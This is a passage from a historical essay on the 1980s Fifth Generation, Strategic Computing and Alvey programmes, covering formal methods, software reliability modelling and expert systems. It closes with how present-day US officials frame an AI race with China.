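Karatsu also chaired ICOT's committee on social needs, a likely place for members to have discussed errors and misuse. Gaines describes the committee's place in the organisation but not its debates. Neither his survey nor the published conference minutes contain a warning comparable to CPSR's. But one Western survey and one set of minutes cover only a small part of ten years of work, much of it recorded in Japanese, so they cannot show that ICOT's researchers neglected the subject.

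ICOT's researchers also had less immediate cause to take up the warnings. Their applications were demonstrations that nobody relied on, so a wrong answer did no harm beyond embarrassing a researcher. The risk would have come later if the project had succeeded, because its planners wanted to put expert knowledge into machines that anyone could use at home. A ship's officer can often recognise bad advice about ships, but people usually consult a medical program because they know less about medicine than its developers.

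The American warnings and their results were as follows.

| Warning | Who gave it | Response | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was not ready for the chosen applications | Brooks and Everett, 1984 | The Defense Science Board printed their letters as appendices | DARPA kept all three applications |
| AI systems may act wrongly in unforeseen situations | Ornstein, Smith and Suchman of CPSR, 1984–85 | Cooper published a reply | Support in the Pentagon may have grown |
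| A missile shield might fire before the president could decide | Tsongas and Biden, 1984 | Cooper called the question hypothetical | CPSR trusted Cooper less |
| Nobody could know that SDI's software would work | Parnas, 1985 | SDI's panel proposed a decentralised design | Congress's advisers largely agreed with him in 1988, but SDI continued |
| Engineers lacked ways to check expert systems | Lizza and Banks, 1991 | They called for more research | The Pilot's Associate never entered service, for several reasons |

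## What Britain's spending on reliable software achieved

DARPA largely relied on the armed services' existing methods to test its applications. But the Alvey Programme, Britain's response to the same Japanese announcement, made better software one of its four main fields. The Alvey committee proposed spending £70 million of its £352 million on software engineering and £26 million on AI (Ringrose, 1994, *The Bureaucratic Imperative*). Alvey is therefore the best test of whether a programme launched as part of a race can also fund work on reliability.

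### Why Alvey paid for software engineering

The government said in Parliament that the programme's central purpose was to create products and services that Britain could sell in competition with the rest of the world (Hansard, 1983). Software mattered because chips were getting cheaper while programs were not. *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher, 1987), a study based on 61 interviews, cites an official estimate that software often made up three-quarters of the lifetime cost of a large custom-built system. British software firms were growing by about 20 per cent a year, while their foreign competitors were growing by 30 to 40 per cent.

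Alvey's planners wanted programming to be more like engineering than a craft. Their eventual goal was an "information systems factory", a set of linked tools that would automate more of a company's software production and reduce the labour it needed. Reliability was part of the plan because a mistake costs less to correct when it is found early than after delivery. The planners put productivity and exports first, and safety mainly concerned particular customers.

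Some of Keliher's interviewees thought the planners had the wrong customers in mind. One academic said that commercial systems must above all be adaptable, while military systems must be safe and secure, and that Alvey's tools suited military systems. A senior figure in the software industry thought a bank would get very little out of the tools. But when a member of Parliament asked in October 1985 how much of the software work was for defence, a trade minister, Geoffrey Pattie, replied that no project was specifically defence-related (Hansard, 1985). Both sides could be right, because the tools were general but many of the companies that helped design them sold heavily to the Ministry of Defence.

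Pattie expected the government to put £40 million into about 85 software projects. This is what the committee's £70 million implies if the state paid the same share in every field as it did overall:

£70 million × 200/350 = £40 million.

By Ringrose's figures, the government actually contributed £26.5 million. On the same calculation, AI should have received about £15 million, but it received £20 million. Small software houses could not afford to pay half the cost of a project, and few of them had ever done research. The AI researchers, most of them in universities, sent in good proposals quickly while there was money to spend. The figures are therefore not evidence that officials decided to sacrifice reliable software to the AI race.

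### The plan for formal methods

Alvey's software work had four parts: tools for programmers, formal methods, the measurement of reliability, and the use of AI techniques in writing software. Much of it continued research that British computer scientists had chosen before fear of Japan enlarged the budget. The Science Research Council had started a programme on distributed computing in 1977, four years before the Tokyo conference. The programme funded theoretical research on how programs running side by side interact. Rob Witty, who helped to run it, became deputy to Alvey's director of software engineering. According to *The Development and Deployment of Formal Methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2022), he brought the emphasis on formal methods with him.

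Two notations dominated the British work: VDM, which came from IBM's laboratory in Vienna, and Z, which researchers developed at Oxford. Both describe a program by what must be true before and after each operation, and leave open how the program does it. Suppose a company wants a system for booking hotel rooms for its visitors. A specification might contain three statements:

1. At the start, no room is booked.
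2. Before anyone books a room for a visitor, that room must be free.
3. Afterwards, the room belongs to that visitor, and every other booking is unchanged.

Two visitors can therefore never share a room. This rule holds at the start because there are no bookings, and each new booking adds one visitor to an empty room, so no booking can break it.

A laboratory in Harlow that received 12,000 visitors a year had a system of this kind. In a history printed in the specialist newsletter FACS Europe (1994), Bernie Cohen, who worked at the laboratory, describes how Jean-Raymond Abrial, the originator of Z, specified the system. Abrial interviewed Gladys, who kept the records by hand, and wrote a specification from what she told him. He then derived ten consequences from it, put them into plain English and asked her whether each was true. One was that no two visitors shall share the same hotel room.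 If Gladys had answered that married couples often did, Abrial would have found a mistake in the specification that no proof about the program could reveal. His questions were a practical response to Smith's warning about poor specifications.

The largest software project was IPSE 2.5, an "integrated project support environment", or set of tools to support a programming team throughout a project. It cost £5.5 million, and its partners included the computer company ICL, the software company Praxis and the University of Manchester. The project produced Mural, a program that helps people construct proofs, and the atomic energy establishment at Winfrith licensed it. Alvey also paid for a handbook explaining which notation suited which kind of problem.

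Brian Oakley, who directed Alvey, thought the main achievement of its software work was moving formal methods from universities into industry. He expected economic effects comparable to those of the nineteenth-century revolution in civil engineering. The programme's own monitoring officers were more cautious, rating progress as good or excellent in 73 per cent of software projects but commercial use as good or excellent in only 39 per cent. Alvey never produced its information systems factory. Ringrose cites a finding by researchers at the University of Sussex that industry had too few people with the skills to use the results.

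*ICL Technical Journal* suggests a further limit. It explains that the planners knew customers buy whole systems, not just software, but in a programme of only five years they concentrated on methods, theories and tools for software.

### Estimating future failures from past ones

Formal methods aim to prevent errors, but a buyer also wants to know how often a finished program will fail. Alvey paid City University in London £24,000 to study this question from February 1985 to January 1988. According to the Centre for Software Reliability's *Software Reliability Modelling Study* (2004), the researchers worked with "failure counts", records of how many times a program failed in each period of testing. They wrote programs to analyse these records and tested how well reliability models predicted failures far ahead.

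The models assume that a program becomes more reliable as programmers find and correct its errors, so past failures show how fast it is improving. Suppose testers run a program for the same number of hours each week and count 40, 22, 14 and 9 failures. Two simple models fit these numbers about equally well. In one, failures fall by 40 per cent every week. In the other, failures in week *n* equal 40 divided by *n*.

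| Week | Failures counted | Falling by 40% a week | 40 divided by the week number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 22 | 24 | 20 |
| 3 | 14 | 14.4 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 9 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 5 | not yet known | 5.2 | 8 |
| 6 | not yet known | 3.1 | 6.7 |

For weeks 5 to 10, the first model predicts about 12 more failures and the second about 34. A manager who chose the first might release the program much too early, and nothing in the first four weeks shows which model is better.

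A larger Alvey project, which ran from 1986 to 1990, addressed this difficulty. It brought City University £750,000, and its partners included British Aerospace, ICL and Logica. According to the Centre for Software Reliability's *Software Reliability Modelling*, nobody could tell in advance which of the many published models would suit a given program. The researchers developed ways to judge the models by how accurate their earlier predictions had been. In the example, an analyst would compare the week 5 count with both predictions and repeat this each week. If the counts were 8 and 7, the first model would look too optimistic and the analyst would rely on the second.

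This useful result took about 3 per cent of the government's spending on Alvey's software projects. But a prediction holds only if people use the program much as the testers did, so it is of little use for situations that nobody tested.

Another Alvey project tried to measure the structure of software directly, to judge how complex or sound a design was. *Software metrics*, an account by people who worked on it, reports failures as well as achievements and explains that the concept of software measurement changed fundamentally during the project.

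### Formal specification in industry

The best-known British use of formal methods began before Alvey and without its money. At the end of 1981 IBM's laboratory at Hursley signed a contract with Oxford University to specify parts of CICS, a program that banks and shops use to process transactions, in Z. By 1988 CICS contained well over half a million lines of code. IBM reported that its engineers found more problems early on and fewer later, but the graph it published had no numbers on the vertical scale. IBM and Oxford won a Queen's Award in 1992. But when some of the researchers met again in 2011, they could find little trace of Z at Hursley. One senior manager had told the researchers, "I hate mathematics." Supporters of Z had moved to other jobs, and less sympathetic managers had taken over the decisions.

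Praxis had more lasting success because it made formal methods part of how it worked. When it bid for an information system for air traffic controllers at the five London airports, it first wrote a VDM specification and sent the customer more than 100 questions about what the requirements meant. It was then confident enough to promise free repair of any major fault for five years. The system failed so rarely that the controllers' employer later had to ask Praxis to retrain its staff in restarting it. This account comes from Martyn Thomas, who founded Praxis, and Cliff Jones, who helped to create VDM, so it is not neutral. But they are frank about failures elsewhere, and two outside researchers who studied the project's records concluded, with many reservations, that formal methods can contribute to very reliable programs.

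Formal methods cost much more when they were applied after the software was written. The computer system for shutting down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency had about 100,000 lines of code, which the American company Westinghouse had written without a formal specification. The British regulator wanted a formal check, so a team that grew to more than 80 people translated the design documents into mathematics and compared them with the code. The work took from 1989 to 1993 and cost £7 million, or about £70 a line.

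### VIPER and the meaning of proof

The Ministry of Defence had its own project in this field. Its research establishment at Malvern designed VIPER, a simple microprocessor meant for uses where a failure could kill people. The designers described it at four levels, and a complete proof would have shown that each level matched the one above:

1. a specification of what each instruction does to the data in the chip and its memory
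2. a description of the main steps the chip goes through to carry out an instruction
3. a plan of its larger parts, such as the arithmetic unit, and how they connect
4. the circuit of logic gates from which a manufacturer would make it

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie recounts this in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001). Avra Cohn of Cambridge University used a proof-checking program called HOL to show that the second level matched the first, and completed part of the much harder work on the third. The Malvern team relied on systematic simulation to check the circuit itself. The chip's promoters nevertheless advertised it as proved to conform to its specification. Cohn warned against reading too much into such words, since a proof can concern only a description of a chip and not the physical object. American specialists who reviewed the work for NASA concluded that the designers had checked VIPER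 by normal engineering methods but had not formally verified it.

Charter Technologies, a small company that had bought rights to VIPER, sued the ministry in 1991, claiming that it had misrepresented what had been proved. The company went out of business before the trial, so no court ruled on what counts as a proof. The dispute was over the evidence for the chip rather than an accident. It shows how easily a sound but partial result can be overstated when someone has to sell it. Cohen mentions repercussions as far away as the Australian railways, and thinks the affair brought formal methods firmly into law and commerce.

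VIPER was not one of Alvey's software projects. Pattie told Parliament that the Malvern establishment's only part in those projects was the unpaid supervision of one £10,000 academic study, though it was discussing a small role in IPSE 2.5.

### The safety standard

In May 1989 the Ministry of Defence published a draft standard, 00-55, for safety-critical software in military equipment. Suppliers would have to specify such software formally and prove that it met the specification. Several defence companies tried to have the draft withdrawn, but the ministry issued it as an interim standard in 1991 and applied it to a system that helps helicopters land on ships. Praxis developed that system using Z. The full version of 1997 kept the requirement for formal specification and proof, but the third version dropped it and recommended that suppliers follow civil standards.

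The main international standard for such systems, IEC 61508, recommends formal methods for the most critical software but does not require them. Jones and Thomas blame large European companies, which repeatedly blocked attempts to make them compulsory. For equipment in continuous use, the standard allows the most critical functions a chance of dangerous failure of no more than one in 100 million per hour. By the rule that *n* trials without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 3/*n*, testers would need

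3 × 100,000,000 = 300 million hours,

or about 34,000 years, to show this by testing alone. A supplier therefore needs some other evidence, and proof is one of the few kinds available. The ministry had a good reason for its original rule, even though a proof cannot supply the whole of that evidence either.

Companies had a reason to resist even when they believed the methods worked. Thomas attended a meeting at which Britain's air traffic service considered offering its regulator formal proofs for a new system. Someone objected that the regulator might then always expect evidence that strong.

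The main pieces of work had different paymasters.

| Work | Who paid for it or ordered it | Connection with Alvey |
|---|---|---|
| IPSE 2.5 and Mural | Alvey and its industrial partners | Alvey project |
| Reliability models at City University | Alvey | Alvey projects |
| CICS in Z | IBM | None in funding; Jones advised on CICS and later worked on IPSE 2.5 |
| London air traffic system | The air traffic service | Praxis was a partner in IPSE 2.5 |
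| Check of Sizewell B | Ordered by the nuclear regulator | None in funding |
| VIPER | Ministry of Defence | None in funding |
| Standard 00-55 | Ministry of Defence | None in funding; the ministry was one of Alvey's sponsors |

Alvey's money therefore contributed little to the most famous results. It helped keep the same small community of researchers and companies at work, but several of them already had customers and would probably have continued without it.

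### Hoare's reassessment

Tony Hoare, whose work in the late 1960s supplied much of the logic for proofs about programs, led the Oxford group that worked on CICS. In 1996 he published *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* Programs had grown far too large for anyone to prove correct, yet they failed much less often than he and his colleagues had feared. He thought proof had played only a small direct part in this. He credited methods that other engineers also use, including careful design review, thorough testing and the steady removal of errors from products already in service, as well as programmers' habit of adding checks in case other parts of a program went wrong.

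Haigh recalls in *Assembling A Prehistory for Formal Methods* that MacKenzie named this puzzle the "Hoare Paradox". The finding is awkward for Alvey, because the programme had spent money on a problem that turned out to be less serious than expected. However, it does little to answer Parnas, because nobody could have corrected a missile shield through years of use.

Hoare thought that formal methods had given programmers a better understanding of what they were doing. Haigh's education supports this. When he began a computing degree at Manchester in 1991, the introductory course taught students to write VDM specifications along with their first programs, from a textbook the university had used since 1986. He came to see specification as a useful way to work out what a system should do, and proof as secondary. But he found little demand for VDM when he later worked as a programmer, and does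 not know whether his classmates ever used it.

Better evidence comes from companies that adopted formal methods decades later. Peter O'Hearn, a computer scientist whose company Facebook bought in 2013, built tools that look for errors in Facebook's programs as engineers write them. He told Jones that the engineers accepted the tools partly because they were well designed and partly because basic computer science was much more widely known than in the 1980s. Amazon also uses formal methods for its computing services. Together, these cases make it plausible that the teaching mattered more than the tools, but they don't show that Alvey's £26.5 million was responsible for this adoption, since many countries taught these ideas.

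### Alvey's AI projects and the dispute over SDI

Britain's Alvey programme paid for work on both reliable software and AI, but made little attempt to apply the first to the second. Its software engineers and AI researchers worked mostly in parallel, with separate directors, budgets and committees. They also had almost opposite attitudes to knowledge. The software engineers wanted exact statements of what a program must do, while the AI programme set out to put rules of thumb, and even "best guesses", into computers. One of the four parts of the software plan connected the two fields, but its purpose was to use AI in tools for programmers. Neither field's stated aims included finding a way to check expert systems, and the managers of the American Pilot's Associate still lacked one in 1991.

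SDI affected both groups. In December 1985 Britain became the first American ally to agree to take part in the research. Richard Ennals, who managed research on logic programming at Imperial College in London, resigned that year in protest. In *Star Wars: A Question of Initiative* (1986) he argued that SDI would draw British researchers from civil work in advanced computing into an American military programme. Ennals was a committed opponent of SDI, so his book is better evidence of what troubled researchers than of how many changed their work. But Britain did have civil AI research that SDI could draw people away from. Keliher found that only one of the Ministry of Defence's research establishments had joined Alvey's AI projects, despite the professed interest of senior defence officials, although a few of the projects had an obvious military use.

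Specialists in formal methods found the offer harder to dismiss, because SDI needed what they studied. Cohen lists SDI, along with the British and American intelligence services, among the agencies that offered large sums for their research in the 1980s. Some of his colleagues found these sponsors so distasteful that he described their feelings with Oscar Wilde's joke about fox hunting, "the unspeakable in full pursuit of the uneatable". Researchers who thought Parnas was right faced a further difficulty, since taking the money might suggest that the shield's software could be made trustworthy.

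### Proofs written with AI

The shortage of skilled people that held back Alvey's results lasted for decades. Engineers in Australia later spent 20 person-years proving the correctness of seL4, a small program at the heart of an operating system. AI has now changed how much human work such proofs require. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases, Claude found errors and corrected them before completing the proof.

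The properties proved are narrower than the full specifications Alvey's researchers had in mind. One proof, for example, shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Almost everyone who uses a program wants it to be free of such crashes, so nobody has to interview users before specifying this property. Proofs about what a program is for still depend on someone asking its users the right questions.

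## Why the programmes ended and what they left

The Alvey Programme ended in 1990, Strategic Computing in 1993, and the Fifth Generation project, with its follow-on, in 1995. Only Strategic Computing lost expected funding, and the first cuts barely affected its AI research. The programmes' endings were therefore not a single collapse, even though AI companies were also losing money in the late 1980s.

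### Strategic Computing fades away

The cuts began late in 1985, when Congress reduced military research spending and DARPA lost $47.5 million. That December Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which imposed automatic cuts to balance the federal budget by 1990. The Pentagon had to absorb half of the first year's $11.7 billion in cuts. Reagan exempted SDI, so other military research took deeper cuts. Roland and Shiman show that DARPA's two computing offices took 62 per cent of the cuts to the agency's technical offices, and that their combined budget fell from $244.5 million in January 1986 to $169.4 million in July.

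Strategic Computing never received the sums in its original plan.

| Year | Planned | Received |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $95m | $68.2m |
| 1986 | $150m | $104m |
| 1987 | $150m | $102.3m |
| 1988 | $150m | $132m |

Over these four years the Strategic Computing Initiative received about $407 million, a quarter less than the $545 million its managers had planned. The 1985 shortfall arose largely because DARPA had transferred projects such as the gallium arsenide chips to the Strategic Defense Initiative. The 1986 figure excludes $12 million that Congress reserved for a computing centre at Syracuse University. DARPA's new leaders were also keen on other projects, including an aerospace plane that cost $100 million in 1987.

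Strategic Computing, which critics had once suspected of hiding money for SDI, was now short of money partly because Reagan had protected SDI's budget. Stephen Squires, who ran the programme's work on new computer designs, advised the SDI office on its own computing, and in exchange it contributed $15.2 million to his projects in 1987 and $209.2 million in all by 1992. Squires also had to cut spending, by less than 4 per cent on his experimental parallel machines and by 86 per cent on everything else, including general software and programming tools.

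Jack Schwartz, who thought AI lacked the ideas it needed, took over DARPA's computing office in the autumn of 1987. Spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million that year to less than $31 million in 1989. On his first trip to the west coast, he gave each contractor fifteen minutes or less to justify its funding. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon showed him measurements of three years' progress in speech recognition, autonomous driving and language, and he replied that he "didn't see any new ideas". He nevertheless gave more money to speech research and to Navlab, the university's driverless van, and started small programmes in machine learning and neural networks.

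Meanwhile, Squires had set a new goal of building a computer that could carry out a trillion operations a second. Such a machine would help scientists forecast the weather or design drugs, but it did not have to reason. In 1989 he drafted a plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing, which made machine intelligence a part of software instead of a separate area. DARPA never published the plan. It had already stopped issuing annual reports on the programme, and its director, Craig Fields, did not mention Strategic Computing when he testified to Congress in March 1990. By then the government was preparing a larger programme in high-performance computing. Congress approved it in December 1991, and it took over Squires's work.

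Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993 without an announcement. Congress had paid about $1 billion for the programme to develop machine intelligence. It failed to do so, and Congress never asked DARPA to explain why.

### Planned endings in Japan and Britain

The Fifth Generation project had no comparable crisis. It ran for its planned term and ended without a commercial product. MITI then paid for a smaller two-year follow-on, which cost about 3 billion yen, or 1.5 billion a year, compared with an average of about 5 billion a year before it. ICOT closed in 1995. The institute was temporary and its researchers had employers to return to, so nobody had to cancel the project. The ending was still not a success, since those employers had declined to turn the machines into products.

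Alvey also ended on schedule, but many participants had hoped for a second programme. In April 1988 Dr Bray, a member of Parliament, complained that the lack of one had "left a void" in government support. According to Hansard (1988), the minister, John Butcher, agreed that there was no follow-up as such. He pointed to about £84 million over five years for work that continued some of Alvey's projects, and to the European research programme ESPRIT, whose second phase had been approved by governments that week. Hansard's *Alvey programme* records that ministers launched a successor, the information engineering advanced technology programme, in mid-1988.

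Alvey's successor was much smaller. Ostler compares Alvey's £200 million over five years with less than £60 million over three, a fall from £40 million a year to under £20 million. He also writes of the government cutting off 90 per cent of the money for collaboration within Britain, but his figures suggest a cut of little more than half. The state also set tighter limits on how much of companies' costs it would pay, and fewer companies applied than officials had hoped.

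Timothy Walker, who directed the new programme, argued for doing less. He reasoned that a second attempt would be unnecessary if Alvey had helped to break down the barriers to collaboration, and would not help if Alvey had failed to do so. That argument holds only if barriers were the whole problem and would stay down once the money stopped. A company may know whom to work with and still find long-term research too expensive to pay for alone, which was one of the original reasons for the programme. Ostler adds that research takes longer than five years, and that a government which builds up a field and then withdraws makes researchers doubt whether it is worth entering. Alvey's AI researchers suffered most from this. Oakley said that their plan had always been for ten years, but by the time a committee proposed what should follow Alvey, AI was no longer a priority.

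### Why American AI lost money

Budget politics best explains the first cuts. Between January and August 1986, DARPA's budget for new computer designs fell by more than a third, from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million, while the AI budget fell by 8 per cent, from $21.5 million to $19.8 million. The next year AI had $22.9 million, more than before the cuts. If DARPA had been punishing AI for its failures, AI should have lost the most in 1986.

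Schwartz's cuts were different because he chose AI deliberately and could point to broken promises. The most important was DARPA's promise of a general-purpose expert system that people could adapt to any subject by supplying the rules. It was to hold 30,000 rules and apply 12,000 a second. In 1984 DARPA hired Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two young companies that Feigenbaum had helped to found, to build it. Each produced software that some customers used, but neither could combine all the planned abilities in one system. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the work at Teknowledge, still gave 10,000 rules as a goal in a 1987 encyclopedia article. When he revised the article for the 1992 edition, he predicted no speeds.

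The companies' record only partly explains Schwartz's cuts. He had already argued, in an article for the same encyclopedia, that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for narrow tasks and that AI had no general principles to build on. He therefore arrived expecting failure, and Carnegie Mellon's measurements did not change his mind. His successor, Barry Boehm, took over in November 1989 and soon restored the money. Boehm had been sceptical about AI too, but leading researchers visited and persuaded him that the field depended on DARPA. AI's results had not improved enough in two years to account for the reversal, so much of the fall and recovery in DARPA's AI funding depended on who held the post.

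Cheap computers did more damage to AI companies than to AI research. In the early 1980s, serious AI programmers used Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run programs written in Lisp. By the late 1980s, ordinary workstations could do the same work. If cheaper hardware was the main cause of the slump, companies that depended on Lisp machines should have suffered while those that sold AI software for ordinary computers did better.

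*Expert systems* (Johnson, Hewett and colleagues, 1988) describes a "terrible period" in 1987 and 1988. Symbolics, which made Lisp machines and was the largest company in AI, suffered a dramatic reversal, and the four leading American sellers of AI software all lost money. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) reports trouble in those years among companies whose products ran on Lisp, but good sales of expert-system software for mainframe computers in 1989. The newsletter relied on what the sellers told it and admitted that its method was "less than scientific", so it probably made the market look healthier than it was. Teknowledge had trouble because its software ran on Lisp. General Motors, one of its main investors, wanted programs in C, a language that ran on almost anything, but the company's second DARPA contract did not allow it to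 spend the agency's money on converting its software from Lisp.

The end of the Cold War came too late to have caused any of these cuts. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, after Schwartz had left, and the Soviet Union broke up two years later. The White House asked for $638 million for high-performance computing in 1992, $149 million more than the year before. Spending on advanced computing should have fallen if a fading military threat had ended the programme. The end of the Cold War did affect how DARPA presented its work, and Squires's unpublished plan dropped the military tone of the original.

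Fear of Japan also persisted, but it now centred on other technologies. The White House science office's 1987 strategy for high-performance computing warned that the Japanese and Europeans threatened the American lead in fast computers and networks. The same kind of warning had raised money for AI in 1983, and now it raised money for computers built for numerical calculation. Even so, President George Bush's administration disliked government interference in markets, and Fields lost his post as DARPA's director in April 1990 after he used the agency's money to support an American company that was also courting Japanese investors.

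### Whether unreliability was a cause

If Smith and Parnas were right about expert systems, we would expect companies that bought them to have abandoned the systems because they gave wrong answers or needed too much upkeep.

In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) investigated what had happened to some of the first commercial expert systems. Most had fallen out of use between 1987 and 1992, but about a third were still thriving. Gill found that many systems were short-lived mainly because users did not accept them, their developers left, companies struggled to move from development to maintenance, or priorities changed. Their short lives did not come from a failure to meet technical or economic goals.

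This supports Parnas's point about upkeep more than his point about wrong answers. A program made of one specialist's rules needs somebody who understands both the rules and the subject, and it slowly goes out of date when that person leaves. Users may have rejected some systems because they had caught mistakes, which a company might record as an acceptance problem. A system can also meet its technical goals and still be unreliable if nobody set a goal for unexpected cases, and DARPA had generally not set one. Gill therefore does not rule out unreliability as a cause, although he gives little reason to think it was the main one.

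In Strategic Computing, unreliability helped keep the land vehicle and the Pilot's Associate from entering service, so no soldier or pilot depended on them. The Navy did use its planning programs and built them into a larger system. Roland and Shiman record no accident or wrong decision in the field that led DARPA to cut its spending. Unreliability contributed indirectly, because Schwartz would have found it much harder to cut a programme with a driverless vehicle in service. Feigenbaum later conceded that the first generation of expert systems had been narrow, brittle and isolated.

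### What Strategic Computing left

One of the most useful results was MOSIS, a service that made chips from designs university researchers sent over a network. Making a batch of chips is expensive, so MOSIS put many designs on the same silicon wafer and divided the cost. If a batch costs $60,000 and forty groups share it, each pays $1,500, which a professor can afford for a class of students. DARPA had set up MOSIS before Strategic Computing, but the programme paid for more researchers to use the service and for finer circuits. No company took MOSIS over as a business, and DARPA continued to support it as a public good.

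The parallel machines were a greater technical success than a commercial one. The best known was the Connection Machine, built by a new company, Thinking Machines. The second model, from 1987, had about 65,000 simple processors, and DARPA placed at least sixteen of these machines with various organisations. In March 1991 the Connection Machine set a speed record of 5.2 billion arithmetic operations a second, and two months later a machine that Intel had developed under a DARPA contract reached 8.6 billion. Many computer scientists had doubted that machines with so many processors would be practical.

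But these machines were very hard to program. In 1993 Congress's auditors complained that DARPA had overemphasised hardware while the software remained primitive. Squires's 1986 decision to protect the machines at the expense of programming tools is probably part of the reason. Alic, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that 90 per cent of Thinking Machines' computers went to federal agencies or defence contractors. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

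Speech recognition had a better record than any other part of AI in the programme. DARPA had stopped funding it in 1976 because progress was so slow. Recognition programs in the 1980s combined two kinds of statistics. The first estimated the probability that a stretch of sound represented each of about fifty basic speech sounds, and the second recorded which words tend to follow one another. "Right" and "write" sound the same, so the first kind cannot distinguish them. But if "turn" comes before "right" 99 times for every time it comes before "write", a program that chooses "right" whenever the sound follows "turn" should be correct 99 times in 100.

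DARPA also gave every research group the same recordings to test its program on, and compared the results at annual meetings. Everyone could see whose program made fewer mistakes, so it was hard for a group to exaggerate. By the autumn of 1989, a system called Sphinx could recognise a vocabulary of 1,000 words from any speaker with 94 per cent accuracy, almost as fast as people talk. Such programs still failed when there was noise or the speaker was under stress, so they were more useful in an office than in a fighter aircraft.

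Vision, which the land vehicle depended on, fell furthest short of its goals. The two fields had the same sponsor and similar deadlines, so the difference between them must have come largely from the problems themselves and from researchers' ideas for solving them.

DART, a program for planning military transport, was a late project with modest aims. Planners moving an army had to decide which ships and aircraft to use, how to load them and what route each should take. Planning a large move by hand could take weeks, and DART was meant to reduce this to hours. In 1990 the American forces used it to move the Army's VII Corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART's contribution to the Gulf War justified everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI, but they give no calculation, so the claim is best treated as a sign of how pleased the users were. Boehm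 had picked DART and a few similar projects because they were realistic answers to definite problems, which is close to what Brooks had recommended in 1984.

By the autumn of 1988 DARPA estimated that the programme had helped 100 people earn doctorates in computer science and 120 earn master's degrees. Over about four years, that was 25 doctorates a year, equal to roughly a ninth of the 225 or so that American universities were producing annually when the programme began. Some of these students would have finished without DARPA's help, but the contribution was substantial for a field short of teachers.

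Strategic Computing had little to do with networking, the technology that mattered most in the next decade. Barry Leiner, who managed DARPA's network research, kept that work out of the programme until the late 1980s to avoid the publicity and politics. *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a 2004 review in Times Higher Education, asks what would have happened if the money had gone to networks instead of AI. It might not have changed much, since other budgets paid for the early internet and it grew quickly anyway.

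### What Alvey left

Britain examined its programme more carefully than the United States examined its own. The Department of Trade and Industry and the Science Research Council commissioned Guy's *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (1991), an official study of more than 200 pages.

In *Look Back in Alvey*, Oakley, the programme's director, credits it with better collaboration between companies and universities, a pool of highly skilled people, and new techniques that industry adopted. But he concedes that it had not yet led to many commercially successful products. He blames this partly on high interest rates, which discouraged companies from investing, and argues that no research programme can succeed commercially without a climate that favours investment. Oakley had an interest in defending the programme, but his argument is plausible. For example, if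 a company borrows £1 million at 5 per cent, it owes about £1.28 million after five years, so an investment that returns £1.5 million by then makes a profit. At 12 per cent, the company owes about £1.76 million and makes a loss.

Ostler is more critical of Alvey, writing that Britain had a smaller chip industry in 1990 than when the programme began, and that software engineers were no closer to methods industry could adopt. Keliher concluded in 1987 that Alvey had left industry more dependent on the government. The programme had failed by the government's own standard, which was to create products that Britain could sell to the world.

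Alvey's most lasting achievement was collaboration. Stansell reported that the programme had become a model for joint research throughout Europe and had helped to bring leading scientists back to Britain. Ostler accepts that it brought together people who would otherwise never have met, but he sees no evidence that this helped companies adopt new technology faster. Collaboration also spread beyond Britain, although its original purpose was national. In 1992 Treleaven, of University College London, said that his college had closer ties with Philips, Siemens and Thomson, which were Dutch, German and French, than with any British company.

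### The American lead over Japan

Roland and Shiman judge that the American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew during the ten years of Strategic Computing. Members of Congress who had funded the programme as a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project could therefore feel that it had served that purpose.

The American lead over Japan may have grown partly for reasons other than Strategic Computing. Japan had committed its best-known AI project to logic programming and special machines, and some of Strategic Computing's supporters thought Japan would have fallen behind whatever the United States did. American companies were also spending far more on computing than DARPA. Roland and Shiman divide the credit among chip and computer manufacturers, research consortia, Microsoft, and even the film and games industries, which set the world standard in computer graphics.

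Some of the $1 billion paid for projects DARPA was already supporting, but nobody has worked out how much. Measuring what the programme added would require an estimate of what the government would have spent on the same research without it. Alic points out that Roland and Shiman do not say how much DARPA or other agencies spent on similar work before and after the new money arrived.

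## How far the 1980s are a guide to today's race rhetoric

American officials began to speak of an AI race again after 2017, this time against China. As in 1981, a foreign government's plan started the alarm. China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and an American defence contractor and a Washington think tank soon called the contest at least as consequential as the space race. AI now works, so the mistaken alarm about Japanese AI is not enough reason to dismiss the alarm about Chinese AI.

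### The race in official statements

*America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, begins: "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." In the White House's announcement (2025), Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called winning "non-negotiable". The plan proposes to win by removing regulations, building data centres and power supplies, and persuading other countries to use American AI. It also calls for research on how to understand, control and test AI systems, so it does not treat safety merely as an obstacle.

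Other statements came closer to doing so. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance's worry that if Americans paused for safety, they might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." It also quotes Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who ordered the armed forces to adopt AI quickly and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, reminded a summit in New Delhi that Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

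In September 2026, President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Early in October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he would not cooperate with China on the subject, despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping. The language is bipartisan. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that a country that falls behind China on AI "will fall behind everywhere".

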